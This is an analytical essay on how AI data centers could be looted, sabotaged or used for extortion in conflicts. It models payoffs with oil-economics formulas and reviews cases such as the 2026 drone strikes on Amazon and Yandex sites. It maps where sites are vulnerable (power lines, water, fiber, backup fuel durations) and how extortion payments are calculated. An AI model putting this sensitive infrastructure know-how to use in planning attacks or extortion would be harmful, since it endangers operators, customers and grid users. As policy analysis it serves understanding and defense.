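Bitcoin miners don't need to find buyers for their computing power. Their machines make huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the network automatically pays the winner in new coins. Besides the machines, a miner needs electricity and a modest internet connection.

Few documented cases of cryptocurrency mining involve rebels. In 2018 the security firm Recorded Future found nearly a thousand devices mining Monero on YemenNet, the internet provider the Houthis control. Most were probably hacked routers, and criminals were hijacking routers in many countries at the time, so the finding is weak evidence that the Houthis were responsible. Government forces have mined more openly. Venezuela's army opened its own mining center in 2020. Breakaway Abkhazia, which has cheap hydropower, legalized mining the same year but soon banned it because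 it was causing blackouts.

Virunga National Park in eastern Congo shows that Bitcoin mining can work in the middle of an insurgency. The park began mining in 2020 with power from its own hydroelectric plant, and at its peak reportedly earned about $150,000 a month. It could do this because it was able to build and maintain a power station, which the armed militias in the area did not have.

Bitcoin mining also earns little for the electricity it uses. If a bitcoin sells for $100,000, the network issues 450 a day, and the world's miners together make 10²¹ guesses a second, a machine that makes 2 × 10¹⁴ guesses a second earns $9 a day. It draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so a megawatt of these machines earns roughly $2,600 a day. Renting out the chips at Colossus 2 for $1 an hour per H100-equivalent would bring in about $28,000 a day per megawatt. By this estimate, a captor who mines bitcoin to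 avoid needing customers gives up about nine-tenths of the rental revenue.

A captor couldn't simply switch AI chips to mining cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for that purpose, and Ethereum, which graphics processors used to mine for good money, stopped paying for mining in September 2022. The closest alternative is an online marketplace where strangers rent out spare chips for cryptocurrency. This might suit a group with a few dozen chips, but the marketplace could remove the group, and a large seller would attract attention.

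### The oil threshold applied to compute

The formula that Andersen and colleagues derived for oil gives a rough idea of whom a boom in computing would help. Here *ν* is the share of a country's AI income that comes from sites rebels could reach, *δ* is the fraction of that income they loot, and *γ* is again how much more a dollar does for the rebels than for the government. With illustrative values of *δ* = 0.02 and *γ* = 3, the boom helps the rebels only if *ν* is above

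1/(0.02 × (1 + 3)) = 12.5

Since no share can exceed 1, the boom strengthens the government even if rebels can reach every site. If a dollar does three times as much for rebels as for the government (*γ* = 3), they would have to loot more than a quarter of the income to reverse that result. If they loot only 2%, a dollar would have to do at least 49 times as much for them as for the government, which is conceivable only for a very small band.

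But the formula assumes that the government gets all the income that rebels don't loot. This is roughly true of a state oil company, but a private data center pays only tax. If the government collects a share *t* of what is left, the boom helps the rebels when

*γδν* > *t*(1 − *δν*)

or when *ν* is above *t*/(*δ*(*γ* + *t*)). The table keeps *γ* = 3.

| Share looted (*δ*) | Government gets all the rest | Government taxes it at 20% | Government taxes it at 5% |
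|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Never helps rebels | Never helps rebels | Helps rebels if *ν* is above 82% |
| 0.10 | Never helps rebels | Above 63% | Above 16% |
| 0.30 | Above 83% | Above 21% | Above 5% |

Tax breaks therefore matter a great deal. If a government attracts a data center by taxing its income at only 5%, a protection racket that takes 2% could strengthen the rebels more than the tax strengthens the army.

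As with oil, a boom that strengthens the government could still bring more fighting. With the first set of values and a government that has 90% of the fighting capacity, the model predicts more fighting unless each 1% rise in AI income raises the government's capacity by about 1.4%. AI income pays for a small part of any army, so its effect would almost never be that large. The model probably overstates the danger, though, because it assumes that the winner keeps the income. Oil stays in the ground during a war, but a data center's operators may leave and its chips may become obsolete before the fighting ends.

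### Smaller sites in weaker states

No large AI campus is within rebels' reach today, because the United States, Malaysia and the Gulf states, which host such campuses, face no insurgency able to hold one.

Smaller projects are closer to the fighting. Ethiopia has sold hydropower to Bitcoin miners while fighting insurgents in its Amhara and Oromia regions. In 2025 Pakistan, which faces insurgencies in two of its four provinces, set aside 2,000 megawatts for Bitcoin mining and AI data centers. These national examples don't show how close any building is to an armed group, and investors usually choose safer cities.

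A modest AI site could still matter to a small insurgency. Five megawatts could power about 5,900 H100-equivalents, which would earn some $52 million a year at $1 an hour each. A 10% levy would raise about $5 million a year, only a thirtieth of al-Shabaab's income in 2023 but enough to pay 2,500 fighters $2,000 each. However, the owner could remove the chips instead of paying. If they were H100s in eight-chip servers, they would weigh about 110 tonnes, and either the owner or the rebels could take them away in six trucks. The chips would be worth nearly $150 million at the maker's price, almost 30 years of the levy, so a group that expected the owner to leave would do better to loot the site first. The RSF's trade in satellite dishes shows that a paramilitary force can move electronics across several borders, though AI chips would be harder to sell.

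Ross expected unlootable resources to help governments, and that seems right for large AI campuses. The main apparent exceptions, the Houthis and Islamic State, profited from fixed installations after they had taken over much of a government's role, with ministries, tax collectors and years of control over the same territory. Rebels like these could probably keep an AI data center running for a while, but they would struggle to replace its chips, because export controls and sanctions would stop them from buying legally and smugglers would charge a markup on every server.

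## Sabotage and extortion through power, water and fiber links

In 2000, guerrillas bombed Colombia's oil pipelines 98 times. Ross's 2003 paper reports that rebels were extorting an estimated $140 million a year through such attacks. In Ross's terms, long pipelines make oil highly obstructable.

The extortion worked because each attack cost the guerrillas little and repair crews could usually fix the pipe within days, so the guerrillas could soon threaten it again. The army couldn't guard hundreds of kilometers of pipe through thinly populated country. The oil companies also had reason to pay, since a closed pipeline could easily cost them more than the guerrillas demanded. But paying only partly protected the pipelines. Attacks kept the one from the Caño Limón field closed for most of 2001.

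As in the Sudan example, each outage costs the owner *LT* + *K*, the daily loss times the days lost, plus repairs. If a group can attack a line *n* times a year, the most the owner should pay for a quiet year is

*P* = *n*(*LT* + *K*)

If there are ten attacks a year, and each one stops operations for three days at a loss of $1 million a day and requires $500,000 in repairs, *P* is $35 million. If the owner thinks there is only a 50% chance that the group will keep its word, the limit falls by half.

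Data centers resemble Colombia's oil industry mainly in the lines that supply them with power, water and data. Crews can repair these lines after an attack, so extortionists can threaten them again, while a target destroyed in one attack is of little use to them.

### How long a site lasts without each link

The figures in this table are typical values, and sites differ widely.

| Link | Exposure | Usual backup | How long the site lasts without it |
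|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A few high-voltage lines and substations, mostly above ground | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes on batteries, one to three days on stored fuel |
| Water | Mains and pumping stations | Storage tanks | Hours to days if cooling relies on evaporation, much longer with a sealed loop |
| Fiber | Long cables underground or on the seabed | Other cable routes | Indefinitely for work done on site, but users lose service if every route fails |

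**Power** is the most urgent need, and owners have prepared for its loss more than for anything else. Batteries take over almost instantly and last until generators start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel, and a two-day reserve for a one-gigawatt campus would be about 12 million liters of diesel. Some owners have decided that AI chips don't justify the expense of backup power. Microsoft said in 2025 that for the AI chips at one new campus it would rely on a dependable grid connection instead of batteries and generators. It expected power to be available 99.99% of the time, or all but 53 minutes a year. This is sensible protection against accidents, but a grid's past reliability is weak evidence of how it would withstand deliberate attacks.

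Two arson attacks in Berlin show that restoring a city's power can take days. In September 2025, a fire at two pylons cut off about 50,000 customers, some of them for around 60 hours. In January 2026, a fire on a cable bridge left about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses without power, some for more than four days. Left-wing extremists claimed responsibility for both fires. Their complaints included the technology industry and AI's energy use, and they didn't ask for money. Without deliveries, a data center with two days of diesel would have run out both times, but the roads stayed open and tankers could have reached it.

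**Water** use depends on the cooling system. Some larger data centers use up to five million gallons (19 million liters) a day, according to the Modern War Institute. Replacing that by road would take more than 600 tanker trips a day. Newer systems pump liquid directly to the chips, which reduces water use, and a sealed loop needs very little water once it is full. But the pumps and fans need electricity, so these sites depend less on water and more on power.

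The equipment inside a site can also fail even when it has power and water. In November 2025, an accidental cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped trading on CME, the world's largest futures exchange, for about ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it at first because it expected a quick repair.

Fiber is the longest and least guarded of the three links, but also the easiest to route around. In April 2022, unknown people cut long-distance cables at several places around Paris. Internet service slowed or stopped in several French cities, and operators restored most of it within a day or so. Two cables under the Baltic Sea failed in November 2024. One took about ten days to repair, but most users noticed nothing because their data took another route. When cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned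 customers only of delays.

It is often hard to tell whether a cable was cut on purpose. The industry counts 150 to 200 faults in undersea cables each year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. Finland prosecuted officers of the tanker Eagle S for dragging an anchor across five cables in December 2024, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction. Uncertainty about intent suits a government that wants to do damage without starting a war, but an extortionist has to convince the victim that the damage was deliberate and could happen again.

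European governments have attributed some recent suspected cable sabotage to Russia and its proxies, according to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). The report also describes an attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October 2026, which Russia allegedly commissioned. The target was more likely equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, than the data center itself.

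### When every backup system starts at once

On the evening of 10 July 2024, an equipment failure on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia revealed a weakness in the way data centers protect themselves. The voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load then left the grid at once, more than Colossus 2's computers draw. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the data centers' own protection systems, not the utilities, had switched them to backup power. Some of those systems count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

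The data centers' backup power worked as intended, but their switch to it suddenly left power stations producing more electricity than the grid needed. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centers dropped off the grid and that the surplus could have led to blackouts if operators hadn't cut generation quickly. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, gives a calmer account. It reports that frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and that voltage never reached a dangerous level, though operators had to bring it down.

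PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several neighboring states, recorded another drop in load of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure on one line caused 2,970 megawatts of data centers to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by almost 4%, and operators took nine minutes to restore the balance.

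Power Magazine reports that owners make their equipment so sensitive because switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while losing power to a rack can be very expensive. The industry copied these designs across campuses, so many sites react to the same disturbance in the same way. Owners have little reason to change this, because the grid's other customers bear most of the risk. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to write binding standards. PJM expects the part that requires data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances to follow in 2027.

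### The attacks of 2026

States at war have mostly attacked the buildings themselves. A conservative NBC News count, cited by CEOBS, found 27 attacks on data centers by 17 October 2026, and there have been more since. Such attacks were rare before this year, though Russia fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022.

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage. Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April, and its state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day, according to Georgia Tech.

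Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently so that customers can keep running if one zone goes down. The strikes damaged several zones at once. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that Amazon conceded this was more than it had designed its services to withstand. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

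Iran has also been attacked. On 11 March, a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that held payroll data for the army and the Revolutionary Guards. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike disrupted their salary payments.

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their connections and companies began moving data abroad. Russia justified the attack by saying that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site.

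Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services. Between 8 and 11 October, drones hit three of its six large data centers. Two stopped completely and the third lost part of its equipment, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). Russians couldn't order taxis, read email or make some payments, and banks and shops that rented space from Yandex also lost services. Many services were coming back by 11 October, but Yandex's payment system was not, according to *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (Xinhua, 2026). Some other services were still failing a day later.

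Full recovery is much slower. Experts consulted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), Yandex has given up on restoring 2.84% of the data customers kept in its cloud, perhaps 100,000 terabytes.

| Target | How long the disruption lasted | Who bore the loss |
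|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Over six months, and some data is gone for good | Amazon, and customers with no copies elsewhere |
| Bank Sepah, Tehran | Unclear | Soldiers awaiting pay, and the bank's customers |
| Ukrainian data centers | Unclear | Households, and companies that had to move their data |
| Yandex, Russia | Days for most services, about six months for equipment | Yandex, and customers without backups |

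The owners' losses differed greatly. Amazon's cloud business still had record revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter. Yandex withdrew its forecasts for 2026, which had included revenue growth of about 20%, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). Yandex also shifted some of the loss to its customers by changing its user agreement on the day of the third strike. The agreement now classifies drone and missile attacks as force majeure, events for which Yandex accepts no liability, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* describes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, so how much a customer lost depended largely on whether it had set up backups before the strikes.

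Most of these were ordinary cloud sites, and none was among the world's largest AI campuses. The closest thing to an attack on AI computing was the damage to the sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers. These supercomputers run on NVIDIA A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

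### Destruction, coercion and extortion

By the measure used for oil and diamonds, the attackers captured nothing in any of these cases. But besides destroying a data center, an attacker can use the threat of an attack to change a government's policy (coercion) or to get money (extortion).

| Aim | What the attacker wants | When the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | A weaker enemy | When the site stops | The strike on the Iranian military's payroll |
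| Coercion | A change of policy | When the threatened government gives way | Iran's warnings to Gulf states |
| Extortion | Money | When the owner pays | Colombia's pipelines |

Iran has attacked technology sites and threatened to attack more. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Ten days after the first strikes, a news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran might hit next. In April, the armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the site of Stargate UAE. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. The threats have raised the cost of building in the Gulf, but they don't seem to have changed any policy in Iran's favor.

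Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were also partly coercive, because Kyiv called them a response to Russian attacks on the same kind of target. Retaliation can stop such attacks if both sides have data centers they want to keep, but it can also lead to more attacks.

There seems to be no public record of an owner paying anyone not to physically damage a data center, or even receiving a serious demand for such a payment, although Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) warns that data centers "can be held hostage". The closest cases involve telecom operators. MTN reportedly paid armed groups in Afghanistan, and Hormuud reportedly did so in Somalia.

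The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has paid, since both sides have reason to keep quiet. The banana company Chiquita paid a Colombian paramilitary group for years before admitting it in 2007. But there are reasons to think extortion is rare. The recent attackers were mostly governments that wanted damage more than money. Nearly all large AI sites are in countries where an extortionist would have to hide from capable police. An American owner who paid would risk lawsuits like those against MTN.

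### Why ransomware victims pay

Companies often pay extortionists who attack through software. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a victim's computers, encrypt the data and demand money for the key. The research firm Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion in such payments in 2023 and $814 million in 2024.

In one of the best-known cases, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel line along the American East Coast for about six days in May 2021 after criminals in another country broke into its business computers. The attack stopped the flow of fuel as a bombing would have. Colonial paid the criminals $4.4 million, and the FBI later recovered roughly half. By the estimate used earlier, Colossus 2 would lose $35 million in rental value for each idle day, eight times what Colonial paid.

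Data center operators have also faced such demands. In 2017 the South Korean hosting company Nayana agreed to pay about $1 million after attackers encrypted 153 servers and took down thousands of customers' websites. In 2024 criminals encrypted an Indonesian national data center used by more than 200 government agencies and demanded $8 million. The government refused to pay, although most of the data had no backup. The criminals later released the decryption key for free.

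A ransomware victim can test the key it pays for on its locked files, but a company that pays to prevent a physical attack gets only a promise. Ransomware criminals also face less danger, since they can work from a country that won't arrest them, while anyone who threatens a power line needs people near it.

Backups are reducing the share of ransomware victims who pay. Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to these attacks, found that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, but only about 25% did in late 2024. Many gangs now also threaten to publish stolen data, which a backup can't prevent. A gang that attacked an AI company could similarly threaten to publish its model weights.

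### Protecting the site

After the March strikes, the Emirates began to reconsider their plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The project will probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of filling one ten-square-mile site. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. They may also put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, near an air base that hosts American troops. None of these plans is final, and the developer, G42, says work is progressing as planned.

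Spreading the campus across several sites limits what one attack can destroy. If the five gigawatts were split equally among ten sites, losing one would remove 10% of the capacity. But ten sites need ten sets of power lines and fiber links, which gives saboteurs more places to attack. Training a single model across all the sites is also harder.

Burying a data center protects its servers, but its power and fiber still come from outside, and its heat still has to be sent to the surface. This is less of a problem for a military command post, which needs little power, than for a data center that uses a gigawatt of power and gives off as much heat.

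Air defense makes more sense for a large data center campus than for the scattered wells of an oil field, because the campus has so much value in one place. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion. If air defenses reduced the yearly chance of losing a tenth of it from 5% to 1%, they would save an average of $120 million a year, before counting lost data and customers. They may not work that well, since cheap drones can arrive in large numbers. A company also can't usually run its own missile batteries, so it depends on a government that may have cities and air bases to defend first.

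Insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it. To cover a 5% yearly chance of losing $3 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $150 million a year. Ordinary property policies exclude war, and separate war cover in the Gulf has become much more expensive. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer for technology companies, much as it has for terrorism since 2002. This might keep companies in places where Washington wants them, but cheap government cover would also hide the risk from the people who choose the sites. Insurance money can't restore lost data, and a Russian company that had the money still couldn't easily buy new A100s.

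**On-site power** frees a campus from distant power lines but usually makes it depend on gas. A one-gigawatt plant that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity burns nearly six million cubic meters of gas a day, which is far too much to store cheaply on site. The gas arrives through a pipeline like the ones guerrillas attacked in Colombia, although gas pipelines usually run underground.

An owner who keeps both grid and gas power is much better protected against outages than one who replaces the grid with gas. If each supply is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a site that relies on only one has no power for almost nine hours a year. With both, that would fall to about half a minute if their failures were unrelated, but they are often linked. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, frozen wells and pipes left power stations short of gas. Power cuts then stopped some of the equipment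 that supplied the gas, which made the shortage worse.

### Whether moving the work defeats the attacker

Oil has to travel along a route that someone can block, but computing can be done anywhere with suitable chips, so an owner who loses one site can move the work to another in minutes. If owners could always do this, compute would be much harder to block than oil, and there would be little point in threatening any one campus.

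How well an owner can shift load away from lost sites depends on its spare capacity. Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the others, but when it lost most of three, it ran out of capacity. If an owner has *m* equal sites and wants to be able to lose *k* of them, normal use can't exceed (*m* − *k*)/*m* of total capacity.

| Sites | Losses the system can absorb | Highest safe level of normal use | Capacity needed for each unit of work |
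|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 3 |

Yandex would have had to own twice the equipment it normally used in order to keep running through the October strikes. A cloud region with three zones, like Amazon's in the UAE, would need three times as much to keep running on one zone. Most customers got through the Gulf disaster at lower cost because Amazon could move them to other regions.

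Spare capacity reduces what an extortionist can ask. If the owner can replace a share *σ* of the lost work elsewhere, the highest sensible payment becomes

*P* = *n*[(1 − *σ*)*LT* + *K*]

Suppose someone could cut power to Colossus 2 four times a year, for two days each time, and repairs cost $1 million.

| Share of work replaced elsewhere (*σ*) | Most the owner should pay per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | $284 million |
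| 50% | $144 million |
| 90% | $32 million |
| 100% | $4 million |

Few owners would buy spare AI chips just for this. Enough servers to replace half of Colossus 2 would cost about $16 billion, or more than $3 billion a year over a five-year life, but would lower the highest payment by only $140 million a year. Companies also can't rely on renting replacements at short notice. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that most people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

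An AI company can more cheaply pause its least urgent work. If a developer like OpenAI, which uses about half its compute for research and development, lost one campus, it could stop some experiments at another to keep serving customers. If the paused work is worth a quarter as much as the work that replaces it, the loss falls by 75%, and the company doesn't need to keep spare chips idle. A very large training run is harder to move because few other sites have enough chips linked together. It would probably have to wait for repairs and then resume from its last saved state. Laws also require some government and bank data to stay in the country, which limits where the work can go.

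Oil has one advantage over computing here, because it can be stored. Most large importers keep at least 90 days of imports in reserve, and a blocked well still holds its oil when it reopens. Nobody can stockpile computing, so every hour a chip stands idle is lost.

The computers in a data center can be moved, although CSIS and the Council on Foreign Relations both stress that the data center itself can't. Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location within about two weeks of the last strike. An oil company can't move an oil field. An owner who can take the most valuable equipment away has less reason to pay someone who threatens to keep cutting its power. Moving the chips from a gigawatt campus is slow and risky, though, and requires another building with enough electricity to run them.
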